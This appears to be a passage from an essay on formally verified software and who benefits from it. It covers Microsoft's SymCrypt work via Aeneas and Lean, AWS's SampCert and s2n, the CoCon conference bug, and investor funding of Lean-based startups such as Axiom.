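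Microsoft links proofs to code differently for SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library. Engineers rewrite the code in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean, where people or AI systems prove theorems about it. The proof is then about a translation of the real code instead of a separately written model, so the translator becomes part of the trusted base. According to the Lean FRO's timeline, Microsoft Research reported in July 2026 on verified production algorithms in SymCrypt. Microsoft's products have an enormous number of users, but that number doesn't show how many run the verified algorithms rather than older code in the same library.

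The guarantee can also be very narrow. At Google, Jonathan Protzenko used Aeneas on jxl-rs, a program that reads JPEG XL images. For speed, the program reads one item from a list without checking that the position exists, and he proved that it always does. The proof protects someone who opens a picture from one possible memory error, but it doesn't guarantee that the picture will look right.

AWS Clean Rooms, which lets companies analyse their combined data without showing it to one another, uses a verified Lean library called SampCert. The library adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. It protects the people whose records are in the data, who may not be Amazon customers and don't decide how much noise is enough.

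### What the people served know

In most of these cases, the people using the system make no decision about the guarantee. For example, verified software controls the speed of driverless shuttles at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris. One rule treats a section of track as occupied if something interrupts a light beam at either end. Engineers compared the formal rules with the written requirements by hand, and Huang and colleagues caution that this leaves room for mistakes. Passengers decide only whether to board, which is reasonable because regulators and engineers are better placed to check the guarantee, just as they are better placed to inspect the brakes.

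Amazon uses its formal analysis of s2n, a library that encrypts internet connections, to give customers concrete information about how it establishes security. This helps customers whose engineers can interpret the information, but it won't reach the people who visit those customers' websites.

CoCon, a website for managing academic conferences, is one of the few verified systems whose number of users is known. It came with a proof that it kept submissions and reviews confidential. Two conferences used it, the first with about 70 users and the second, in 2016, with about 110. During the second, a bug in the web interface, which the proof did not cover, made privacy violations possible. That conference was on interactive theorem proving, so its users were probably better able to understand the proof's limits than almost any other group, but there is no sign that this helped them anticipate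 the bug.

When people do have a choice, they may not base it on whether software is verified. Users rejected some of the verified systems in the survey, mainly because the systems did not work with existing software. The rejected systems included ExpressOS, an operating system with proofs about its security.

### Customers and investors

Products that verify AI output are too new to appear in the survey, and their makers disclose more about their funding than about their customers. The Indian Express reported in March 2026 that Axiom, which had about 20 employees, had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Harmonic's valuation was $1.45 billion. Pramaana Labs, another startup that uses Lean, announced $27 million in June. &Truth, whose founders include the Stanford professor Clark Barrett, hopes to verify in hours or days what takes experts years, but Metz doesn't say how many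 customers it has.

These sums show what investors expect. A company can reach such a valuation before it has any users, and the Menlo Ventures partner who spoke of "early signs" that Axiom's technology can help was describing his own firm's investment. Amazon's donation to the Lean FRO in July 2026, the largest in the organisation's history, is slightly better evidence of use, because Amazon already depends on Lean for Cedar and so has a reason to pay for its upkeep. But De Moura also works for Amazon, so the donation is hardly an independent endorsement of Lean.

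Amazon doesn't seem to have published how many companies use Automated Reasoning checks, its product for comparing chatbot answers with written rules. De Moura's January slides list Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among the organisations that use Lean, but this doesn't show how many people use it, because a single research team would be enough to put a company on the list.

Nobody appears to have measured adoption by people who do not program. Almost every count of direct use comes from programming editors, code repositories, specialist forums or university courses, where non-programmers are rare. The human resources employees who approve rules for Automated Reasoning checks would be a good group to study first. Amazon could ask its customers how many of these reviewers have no technical training and how often they change a rule before approving it.
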